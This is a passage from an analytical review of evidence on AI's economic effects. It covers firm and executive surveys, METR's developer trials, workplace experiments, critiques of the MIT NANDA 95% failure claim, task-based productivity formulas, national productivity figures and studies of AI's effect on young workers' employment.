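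Firms' use is just as narrow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of firms that reported using AI used it in three or fewer of the fifteen business functions on the questionnaire. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52%. About two-thirds used AI only to help people with tasks, without replacing any tasks or creating new ones. When the Bureau asked how AI had affected total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% of firms reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change, according to Tabarrok. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

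People who use AI lightly today may come to use it more. Bick and colleagues found that people with more experience of generative AI used it for more of their tasks. They suggest that people make the effort to learn the tool once, for an obvious purpose, and then try it on other things. If that is right, intensity of use will keep rising for some years after adoption levels off. But early adopters might just be more inclined to use AI for many tasks, in which case later adopters won't follow the same path.

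### What executives report and expect

*Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives reported almost no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years. Its US data come from the Atlanta Fed survey that Allen used, so its results and Allen's are not independent evidence.

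Over the next three years, however, the same executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% on average, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. These forecasts are roughly consistent, because producing 0.8% more with 0.7% fewer people raises output per worker by about 1.5%. US executives expected a larger productivity gain of 2.25%. The researchers estimated the job losses at about 1.75 million by 2028 across the four countries. US employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

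These forecasts are far smaller than the 10% to 20% unemployment Amodei warned of. Yotzov and colleagues argue that nobody can foresee AI's effects across the whole economy, but that executives know their own firms better than outsiders do, and averaging their answers combines what they know. The argument is strong for firms' plans and budgets but weaker for what future models will be able to do, which executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week are not especially well placed to judge. The forecasts also cover only the executives' own firms, so they omit jobs lost when a new competitor built around AI takes those firms' customers.

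*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second survey, which asked US finance chiefs similar questions in the same winter. An early version of the paper analysed nearly 750 responses, and a later one used 734. More than half of the firms had already invested in AI, though mostly through small subscriptions. Half said AI would not replace any roles. Together, the answers implied that AI would reduce US employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, or about 500,000 jobs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 260,000 to 740,000. Large firms expected to cut jobs because of AI, while small ones expected to hire slightly more people.

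The two surveys agree fairly well on jobs but not on productivity. The finance chiefs credited AI with raising labour productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025 alone and expected 3.0% in 2026. If 89% of their firms had seen no effect, the share reported in *Firm Data on AI*, the other 11% would have needed gains averaging about 16% to produce that 1.8%. Small gains must therefore have been much more common in the finance chiefs' answers than in *Firm Data on AI*.

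The form of the question may be part of the reason. Finance chiefs chose from ranges, and the researchers counted "1 to 5%" as the midpoint, 3%. A finance chief who thought AI had raised productivity by 1% was therefore counted as reporting 3%. *Firm Data on AI* defined productivity as sales per employee, which is a stricter test because faster work counts only if it shows up in sales. When Baslandze and colleagues calculated productivity from the changes in revenue and employment that the finance chiefs attributed to AI, they found a smaller gain for 2025, about 0.6%.

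Baslandze and colleagues think the gap between 1.8% and 0.6% probably reflects a delay, because quicker decisions and better products take time to bring in revenue. Alternatively, finance chiefs may overestimate what AI has done. To support their data, the researchers show that the same panel's forecasts of sales, prices and wages have been close to the actual results. However, firms record all three in their accounts, but not how much of last year's sales came from AI.

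### Do firms foresee their own use?

Firms in these surveys also report whether they expect to use AI within six months, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. Highfill and Samuels, at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, did so in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, using Census data from 2023 to 2026. They found what they call a learning curve, in which adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and by late 2025 close to forecast.

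Early in the period, AI use grew by 14% instead of the expected 25% or more, but because about 4% of firms used AI at the time, the error was only about half a percentage point of all firms. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports an average error within 2 percentage points across the whole period, with large differences between industries. TechInformed reports that finance and professional services firms were still underestimating their own growth in AI use at the end.

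Firms also anticipated the faster adoption. Goldschlag found that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend until the start of 2025, when it sped up. Both studies suggest that firms' plans are a decent guide to adoption over the next six months.

A national forecast can be accurate even if many individual firms' forecasts are wrong. If five firms in a hundred plan to start using AI but don't, and five others start without planning to, the total is exactly right even though ten firms were wrong. Highfill and Samuels compare shares of firms, so their method can't detect these errors. They also say that confirming the learning curve will take data over a longer period.

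They also tested whether firms got what they wanted from AI, by comparing the reasons firms gave in a 2019 Census survey for adopting AI between 2016 and 2018 with each industry's later output, inputs and productivity. The clearest link was for industries where firms wanted to expand their range of goods or services, which later had faster growth in both labour productivity and total factor productivity. Industries where firms wanted to automate tasks used more capital and bought in fewer services, but showed no statistically significant fall in labour's contribution to output growth. The links to later results were unclear for the other common motives, improving quality and upgrading old processes.

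The findings are weak evidence about today's tools, because these adopters bought AI years before ChatGPT and the data cover whole industries in which most firms had no AI. But they do give a reason to doubt that a firm's stated purpose in buying AI, such as cutting labour, reliably predicts what will follow.

### Unapproved use and the problem of cause

Firms can only report the AI use they know about. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found worker use in 23% of firms but firm use in only 18%, and concluded that staff sometimes adopt AI without a formal decision by the firm. Some do so without permission and have good reason to hide it, for example when they paste client data into a personal chatbot account. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the disagreement between surveys, because executives now report high adoption too. This argument holds for the survey of executives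 but not for the Census survey, in which about seven in ten firms said they did not use AI.

Payment records don't depend on people's memory or candour, but they have other limits. The St. Louis Fed's figure of more than half of businesses comes from an index by Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. The index counts firms that pay an AI company. It covers only Ramp's customers, who may not be typical, and it misses the use of free chatbots and AI features inside other software.

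Hours of use are also becoming a poor measure of how intensively people use AI. A programmer who spends ten minutes instructing a coding agent that then works all night would report ten minutes of use. Allen points out that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment in AI even if most workers barely use it. Surveys of the typical firm would largely miss such concentrated use.

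Surveys also can't establish what AI causes. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that used AI more broadly were also doing better commercially. AI may have helped them, but a thriving firm also has more money and attention for new tools, and Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to adopt AI. In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels studied industries within each state and found that output had grown faster since 2020 where more workers reported using AI. Some of that growth came before ChatGPT existed, so generative AI can't have produced all of it. The pattern did not appear when they used the Census Bureau's measure of AI use by industry instead. They describe their estimates as "descriptive rather than causal".

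## Experiments, pilot projects and productivity statistics

Unlike surveys, experiments can show what AI causes, because they assign the tool at random. But most experiments cover single tasks, and a gain on one task can lead to a much smaller gain in a firm's sales or a country's output.

### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known experiment on AI at work found that AI made people slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 programmers in the trial had worked on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help to improve) for an average of five years. Each programmer listed jobs that the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated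 coin flip to decide, for each job, whether the programmer could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude models that were among the best available.

The programmers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI couldn't improve the result just by producing more code. Earlier studies had often counted lines of code or contributions instead.

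Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it raised their time by 19%. After the trial, they still believed that AI had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their predictions and the results, so their mistake was specifically about AI. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

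Becker and colleagues think the setting explains part of the slowdown. The programmers knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, much of it governed by unwritten conventions that the AI had no access to. The researchers warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. The sample was also small, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% slower to 39% slower. The slowdown is now a historical result about early-2025 tools. The programmers' misjudgement of their own speed matters more today, because much of the other evidence on AI and productivity, including executives' reports about their own firms, consists of people's impressions.

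### The follow-up that developers avoided

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new recruits the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase, so neither result rules out zero effect.

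METR doesn't trust these numbers and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Holding back a few tasks from a trial can hide most of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has eight small jobs that take two hours each by hand, on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two jobs like the one just described. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and about 19 with AI, a saving of 66%. If she submits only the eight small jobs, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

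METR caused some of the problem itself by cutting developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also could no longer say how long any single task had taken, and higher pay wouldn't have solved that.

With its trial in trouble, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate chart that nobody needs. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how wrong developers' estimates were in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them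 and was confident that both were exaggerating. AI very probably sped up experienced programmers by early 2026, but METR's trials can't show by how much.

### From faster tasks to better businesses

Customer service is easier to study than programming because a single company can employ thousands of people doing similar work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), an early and much-cited study, followed 5,172 support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. With it, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and weaker agents gained most, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

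*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a later experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, which measured quality by customers' ratings and by how often customers had to come back for more help. An AI assistant made service faster and raised ratings, but made no difference to how often customers came back. A manager who looked only at speed and ratings would have missed that customers' problems were no more likely to stay solved.

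Alibaba also tested an AI agent that handled some chats itself while workers supervised. According to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), the company randomly divided 647 workers into two groups for 17 days in August 2024. It gave everyone the agent the day after the trial ended, which left no comparison group for measuring long-term effects. The paper came out in May 2026, almost two years after the trial, so even recent experimental papers can describe older AI systems.

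The most encouraging 2026 experiment, *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), studied 515 fast-growing startups. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all of them received access to leading models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice. The firms that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the other group, and they needed no more staff.

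Both groups had AI, so the experiment measured the value of knowing where to use it. The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so the typical startup probably gained much less than the average. One participant's revenue grew from nothing to $40,000 during the ten-week programme, and a few such firms can raise the average a lot when most of the others sell very little. Some of the new sales may also have been taken from competitors, in which case the economy gained less than the startups did.

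Software shows most clearly how gains shrink between a task and a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on when more than 100,000 developers began using AI tools. This wasn't an experiment. They matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and compared what happened next. For developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work alone, the increases were:

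| Stage of production | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Saved sets of code changes ("commits") | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to weak links. People still have to review the code, test it and decide that it is ready, and AI had sped up those steps much less. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows. A value this far below 1 means that more of one mostly can't make up for a lack of the other.

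The standard formula shows how tightly 0.25 limits output. If code (*c*) and human review (*h*) matter equally and both start at 1, finished output is (½*c*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3), where the exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If review stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but any weights give a ceiling. To get past it, firms need to speed up review as well. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer describes some bottlenecks as technical and mechanical tasks that AI isn't yet good at, so better models may ease them.

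New apps became more common in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

In ordinary office work, much of the time saved with generative AI does not seem to lead to more output. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), a review for the International Labour Organization, describes a survey of 5,512 Korean workers. Those who used generative AI said it saved them 3.8% of their working time, which comes to 1.4% of all hours worked in the economy, the same share as in a US survey. Yet the people who saved the most time were not much more likely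 to say they produced more. They spent some of the time on other tasks and some on leisure at work.

### The claim that 95% of AI projects failed

In August 2025, a widely reported claim that 95% of companies' generative AI projects had brought no return contributed to a fall in technology shares. It came from Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, a report of preliminary findings from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, but did not sample companies at random in any of the three.

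The report counts a project as successful only if it got past the pilot stage with measurable performance targets and showed an effect on return on investment, measured after six months, according to the definition quoted by the Marketing AI Institute. BigDATAwire objects that the report counts projects with some benefit but no sustained profit gain as failures, and barely explains how it arrived at 95%.

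A bigger problem is that the headline figure counts companies that never piloted a custom AI tool as failures. According to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, 80% of the companies had never piloted one, and a quarter of the other 20% reported success, which is 5% of the total. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) makes a similar criticism and points out that 40% had successfully put general-purpose language models into use. If these percentages refer to the 52 organisations interviewed, the 5% is two or three companies.

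A success rate of one in four is still low, though it isn't unusual for new technology. Fortune (2025) compared the report with earlier surveys that had not troubled investors, including one from 2023 in which the consulting firm Capgemini found that 88% of AI pilots never reached production. The NANDA report is reasonable evidence that few companies could show a measured profit from custom AI tools by mid-2025. It provides little evidence about how many AI projects fail, and none about the tools of late 2026.

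### A formula for the whole economy

Economists can estimate a national effect from task-level results with a short formula:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Here each task counts in proportion to its share of the economy's costs. If AI makes tasks that make up a tenth of those costs 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for 2% less.

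The economist Daron Acemoglu used this formula in his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He took an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and assumed that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI saved about 27% of labour costs on a task. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving on those tasks was about 14%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over ten years, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

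Both inputs now look low. The 23% came from research on computer vision, which is weak evidence about whether language models pay for themselves, and the 27% came from tests of early chatbots. Suppose that by the mid-2030s it pays to use AI for all of the 20% of tasks that Acemoglu started from. The results from software give two possible values for the saving. Developers who make 180% more commits in the same hours need 64% less labour per commit. If they release 30% more software, they need 23% less labour per release. Labour's share of US output was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, so the savings on total cost are about 34% and 12%.

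| Inputs | Share of tasks | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's 2024 estimate | 4.6% | 14% | 0.7% |
| More tasks, saving as for software releases | 20% | 12% | 2.4% |
| More tasks, saving as for commits | 20% | 34% | 6.8% |

The last two rows are scenarios that assume the rest of office work will become as suitable for AI as programming is now. They range from 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points a year. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper that uses a more detailed version of the same method, gives 0.25 to 0.6 points. Most of the increase over Acemoglu's figure comes from the share of tasks, which is also the hardest input to estimate, given the shallow use that Bick and colleagues found.

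If AI already saves 1.4% of all hours, as workers' reports suggest, it cuts total costs by about 0.7%, the full saving Acemoglu expected by 2034. Either he was far too cautious, or people overestimate the time they save, as METR's programmers did, or the saved time isn't turning into output. The Korean survey at least partly supports the last explanation.

Critics object that the formula covers only cheaper ways of doing existing work. Applied to the internet in 1995, it would have counted the savings on postage and printed catalogues but missed search engines. It also leaves out faster research, which could matter more because its effects build up. If AI raised the growth of total factor productivity from 1% to 1.5% a year, the economy would be about 5% more productive after ten years than it would have been otherwise, and the gap would keep widening. This is a strong objection to treating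 0.7%, or even 6.8%, as a ceiling, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. New products add little if nobody uses them, as with many of the new apps, and research still has slow steps, such as clinical trials that take years even if a model may propose the drug in an afternoon.

### Why the gains might come late

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in ENS-PSL, 2026). People who expect large gains from AI often point out that the gains from computers did eventually appear.

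Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, write that economists took about 13 years to agree that information technology had contributed a lot to growth. During that time, businesses bought far more computers, chips improved faster and statisticians changed their methods. Until 1999, for example, the US accounts didn't treat software as an investment. Most of that contribution came from making computers and investing in them, with limited evidence of wider benefits to the firms that used them.

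Late 2035 will be thirteen years after the release of ChatGPT. If the industries that use AI most have still not pulled ahead of the others in productivity by then, despite better statistics, the comparison with computers will have failed.

Factory electrification illustrates a more specific reason for delay. The economic historian Paul David described how factories once ran on a single steam engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. The first owners to switch to electricity mostly replaced the engine with one big motor and kept everything else, so they gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the floor to suit the flow of work, often in new single-storey buildings. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1900 and about half by 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s.

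If AI is similar, firms that redesign their work should do much better than firms that only buy the tools. The startup experiment supports this, because both groups had the tools and the firms that learned how others had reorganised earned more. The theory would be doubtful if larger experiments found no such advantage, or if new companies built around AI did no better than their older rivals.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned the idea into a theory of measurement called the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and sells $10 million of goods a year. It takes five workers off production for a year to redesign its processes around AI, and sales fall to $9.5 million. Measured productivity drops by 5%, although the firm has built something valuable that the statistics don't count. Later the new processes lift sales to $11 million with the same 100 workers.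 Productivity now looks better than it is, because the figures still omit the investment that made the gain possible. Measured productivity dips and then climbs over time, so its graph is shaped like a J.

*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) provides some evidence for the second half of the curve. Babina, He and Jiang found that AI investment raised productivity by building up lasting knowledge of how to run a particular firm, which people gain by doing the work.

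But the J-curve can explain weak productivity figures only where firms are making large hidden investments. The finance chiefs in Baslandze and colleagues' survey mostly reported small subscriptions, and a firm that buys some chatbot accounts and changes nothing else isn't making such investments. The best test is to follow firms that spent heavily on training and redesign. If their productivity hasn't risen above that of similar firms after several years, the theory is wrong about AI.

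Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI as a "normal technology" includes this slow reorganisation, along with limits that better models don't remove. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, organisations have to test a system in real conditions, regulators have to approve it, and staff have to learn when to rely on it. Much of that learning comes only from use. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the effects on the economy to take decades. Ming Lu, an adviser at the investment firm KKR, reaches a similar view from the history of digital technology. In *The U.S. market has never been more focused on one single bet*, Lu (2026) says investors assume that efficiency gains across the economy will replace data-centre building as the source of growth by 2027, but he expects this to happen much later.

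The clearest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor would be rapid change in a high-stakes industry, such as hospitals or insurers handing most of their important decisions to AI within two or three years of it becoming good enough. They would also be wrong if AI agents began to do the reorganising themselves, because that would speed up the slow human part of adoption. Programming has changed fast enough to count somewhat against them, but programmers, unlike surgeons, can easily test their work and undo most mistakes.

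Productivity figures would be weak in the early years if any of these arguments were right, but they would also be weak if AI just weren't very useful. Weak figures today therefore can't support the idea of a delay, and no figures could disprove it if its supporters kept extending the delay.

### What the national figures show

US productivity has grown strongly lately. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that output per hour in businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.2% in three months. That was the fastest growth since 2020. Quarterly figures vary a lot, so the 2.4% rise over the previous year is a better guide.

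One sign that AI may be affecting the statistics is that productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. To look for AI's part in this, Highfill and Samuels compared the quarter of industries that used AI most with the rest, before and after 2021. The heavy users, which included information and professional services, pulled ahead in both labour productivity and total factor productivity. National accounts may also miss some of AI's benefits, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) cites an argument by Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz that they understate improvements in quality.

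This evidence is weaker than it looks. The faster trend began three years before ChatGPT, and 2.3% is barely above the 2.2% average since 1947. Highfill and Samuels' later period covers only 2022 and 2023, when about one firm in twenty used AI. Their results also became less robust when they changed the date when they assumed AI became widespread. The industries that use AI heavily are also those where people could most easily work from home, so the pandemic may have affected them differently. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the latest year.

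Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, argued the opposite in July 2026 by comparing profit margins (Rogelberg, 2026, *Top economist says AI just hasn’t delivered on the productivity hype*). Between early 2023 and early 2026, margins at the seven largest technology companies rose from about 15% to 25%, while those at the rest of the S&P 500 stayed at around 10%. Slok concludes that AI has paid off only for technology firms, because others have to deal with regulation, data protection and the work of fitting AI into their processes. He thinks dealing with these could take long enough to hurt share prices.

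Flat margins are good evidence that most large companies haven't profited much from AI, but their productivity may still have improved if competition forced them to pass the savings on to customers. Rising margins at the technology giants don't show that AI has made them more productive either, since some of them are selling other companies the chips and computing power for AI.

The effect is probably too small for productivity statistics to settle this argument yet. If workers save 1.4% of all hours and use all of that time productively, AI has added 1.4% to productivity since ChatGPT came out four years ago, or about 0.35 percentage points a year. A routine revision to the Bureau's third-quarter estimate was almost as large. Growth over the year was 0.3 points higher in the December version than in the first, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

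## What employment data show about AI and jobs

By most measures, the US labour market is healthy at the end of 2026. Unemployment fell to 4.03% in November, its lowest since January 2025, and nearly 81% of people of prime working age had jobs, according to Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*. That unemployment rate is far below the 10% to 20% that Amodei warned of. The loss of 6,000 jobs that month is less worrying than it looks, because the labour force grew by only about 337,000 over the past year, compared with more than a million the year before. At that pace, a few tens of thousands of new jobs a month are enough to keep unemployment steady, and statistical noise can easily turn a gain that small into a reported loss.

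Hiring is the weak part of the job market. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1% of payrolls, and hired 5.4 million, or 3.4%. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" market, which suits people who have jobs but is hard on those trying to get one, such as new graduates.

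### How a total can hide an effect

AI could seriously harm one group of workers without changing national employment figures much. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied the payroll records of several million US workers. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of young workers in those occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. That is a loss of roughly 0.6% of all jobs in the sample (10% × 57% × 11%), while total employment in the sample grew by about 6% over the same period.

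The loss is hard to see even in total employment among young workers. It lowered that total by about six percentage points, but growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the drop, so the total fell only 1.9%.

The unemployment rate can miss such an effect altogether, because it counts only people who are out of work and looking for a job. EIG's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* makes this point about young graduates. A graduate who can't find a programming job and goes back to university or waits tables instead is not counted as unemployed.

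### How researchers look for an effect

Nobody can observe which jobs would exist without AI, so researchers compare occupations. They sort them into groups from least to most exposed to AI, set each group's employment to 100 in a starting month, usually November 2022, and check whether employment then changes at different rates across the groups.

In the payroll data, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a 19% shortfall because employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as much as in the rest.

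Blaming AI for this shortfall makes sense only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Rising interest rates are one reason to doubt that, since the US central bank began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. If firms that rely on low interest rates employ many programmers and analysts, exposed jobs would have fallen behind even without AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations barely changed, from 17.9 percentage points to 17.8. The check isn't conclusive, because their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on the production of goods.

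Because of over-hiring during the pandemic, the size of the measured decline depends on the starting date. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen about 30 points, which leaves it about 17 points below its 2018–19 level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that over-hiring can't explain the whole decline, because relative employment in exposed occupations had returned to its pre-pandemic level by November 2022 and kept falling for more than three years. That is a good answer to the claim that the decline only reverses pandemic hiring, but it doesn't rule out a longer-term decline. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* traces a decline in recent graduates' employment advantage back to the 2010s.

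November 2022 is also a questionable starting date. Junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, according to the Harvard economist David Deming in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Firms then needed time to adopt AI. In late 2023, fewer than one in twenty told the Census Bureau that they used it, so AI is unlikely to have caused any gap that opened before then. A gap that keeps widening as more firms use AI is better evidence of an effect.

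The choice of comparison date can reverse a result. In summer 2026, 7.3% of recent US graduates were unemployed, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). That is one percentage point higher than in summer 2022 but half a point lower than in summer 2024.

### Five analyses from late 2026

Those graduate figures come from *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* by Fairlie and Wu (2026), who looked for a jump in unemployment among the class of 2026. Three other analyses are broader. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, regularly checks whether the mix of occupations is changing unusually fast. EconoTimes reported its October update in *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Peter McCrory of Anthropic compared unemployment across jobs by how much Claude automates them, as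 Lichtenberg reported in July. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the policy group RAISE US counted white-collar jobs in a report that Irwin and Brown summarised in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026).

| Analysis | Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab, October | Government household survey | Employment and unemployment against measures of AI use | No clear link |
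| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, August | Payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month | Workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations since November 2022 | 19% shortfall in exposed occupations |
| Fairlie and Wu, September | Government household survey | Graduates aged 22–25 in summer 2026 and the four summers before | 7.3% unemployed, within the earlier range |
| McCrory, July | Official unemployment data and records of Claude use | Workers whose tasks Claude often automates and other workers | No relative rise in unemployment |
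| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, November | Total white-collar jobs | Actual jobs and the 2005–19 trend | 1.5 million fewer than the trend |

The Yale method can detect only a large shift. The researchers reason in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, a smaller share of people would work in the occupations most at risk. That is a sound test of the claim that AI is eliminating office jobs on a large scale. But a loss of 0.6% of jobs, like the one in the payroll data, would hardly change the mix of occupations, so the Yale and Stanford results can both be right.

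McCrory's measure is based on records of what people do with Claude, so it is closer to real use than a score for what AI could do. He found no occupation in the government's database for which Claude handles every task, and he thinks this is why unemployment hasn't risen. An earlier version of the work, Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, also found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but it found signs that hiring of young people had slowed. According to TechInformed, the rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by about 14% since 2022, a barely statistically significant result. Some of those who didn't start such jobs may have stayed in their old ones or returned to education.

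Unemployment rates by occupation also leave out unemployed people who have never had a job, because government statisticians classify the unemployed by their last job. If AI mainly stops people from getting a first job, McCrory's comparison would largely miss that effect.

In November, Kaymak (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland reached a different answer in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*. The paper found that unemployment since late 2022 had risen more in occupations with greater AI exposure, especially among young workers. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, though they were not losing jobs any faster. The disagreement may arise partly because Kaymak ranked occupations by what AI can do, while McCrory ranked them by what people use Claude for. Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores were often poor guides to actual use, so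 the two rankings can differ a lot.

A Goldman Sachs chart that circulated in the autumn also linked AI exposure to rising unemployment in finance, telecoms and other industries outside technology. Wilkins (2026) reports in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* that the Financial Times attached a long list of caveats, including that the evidence came only from the United States. Still, if AI is the cause, one would expect the link to become clearer over time.

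The figure of 1.5 million missing jobs is the gap between projected and actual white-collar employment, not a count of people who lost their jobs to AI. The researchers extended the growth of 2005–19 in a straight line, which gave about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, and found about 31.9 million, or 4.5% fewer. Slower growth of the labour force, which leaves fewer people to fill jobs of any kind, could explain some of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

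The Burning Glass report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Its data on job advertisements are more specific to AI. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average. Across the broader economy, that share was virtually unchanged.

### How strong is the evidence on young workers?

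The payroll study has the largest effect and the most detailed data, and several of its results fit AI better than they fit a general slump. Older workers in the same exposed occupations show no comparable gap, although high interest rates and weak demand should have hurt them too. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mostly use Claude to hand over whole tasks, with no similar fall where people mostly use it to help with their own work. The shortfall also grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

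Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the decline. One problem is that comparing exposed with unexposed jobs is almost the same as comparing graduate with non-graduate jobs. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths halved, from 18 points to 9. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, the gap was 8 points and no longer statistically significant.

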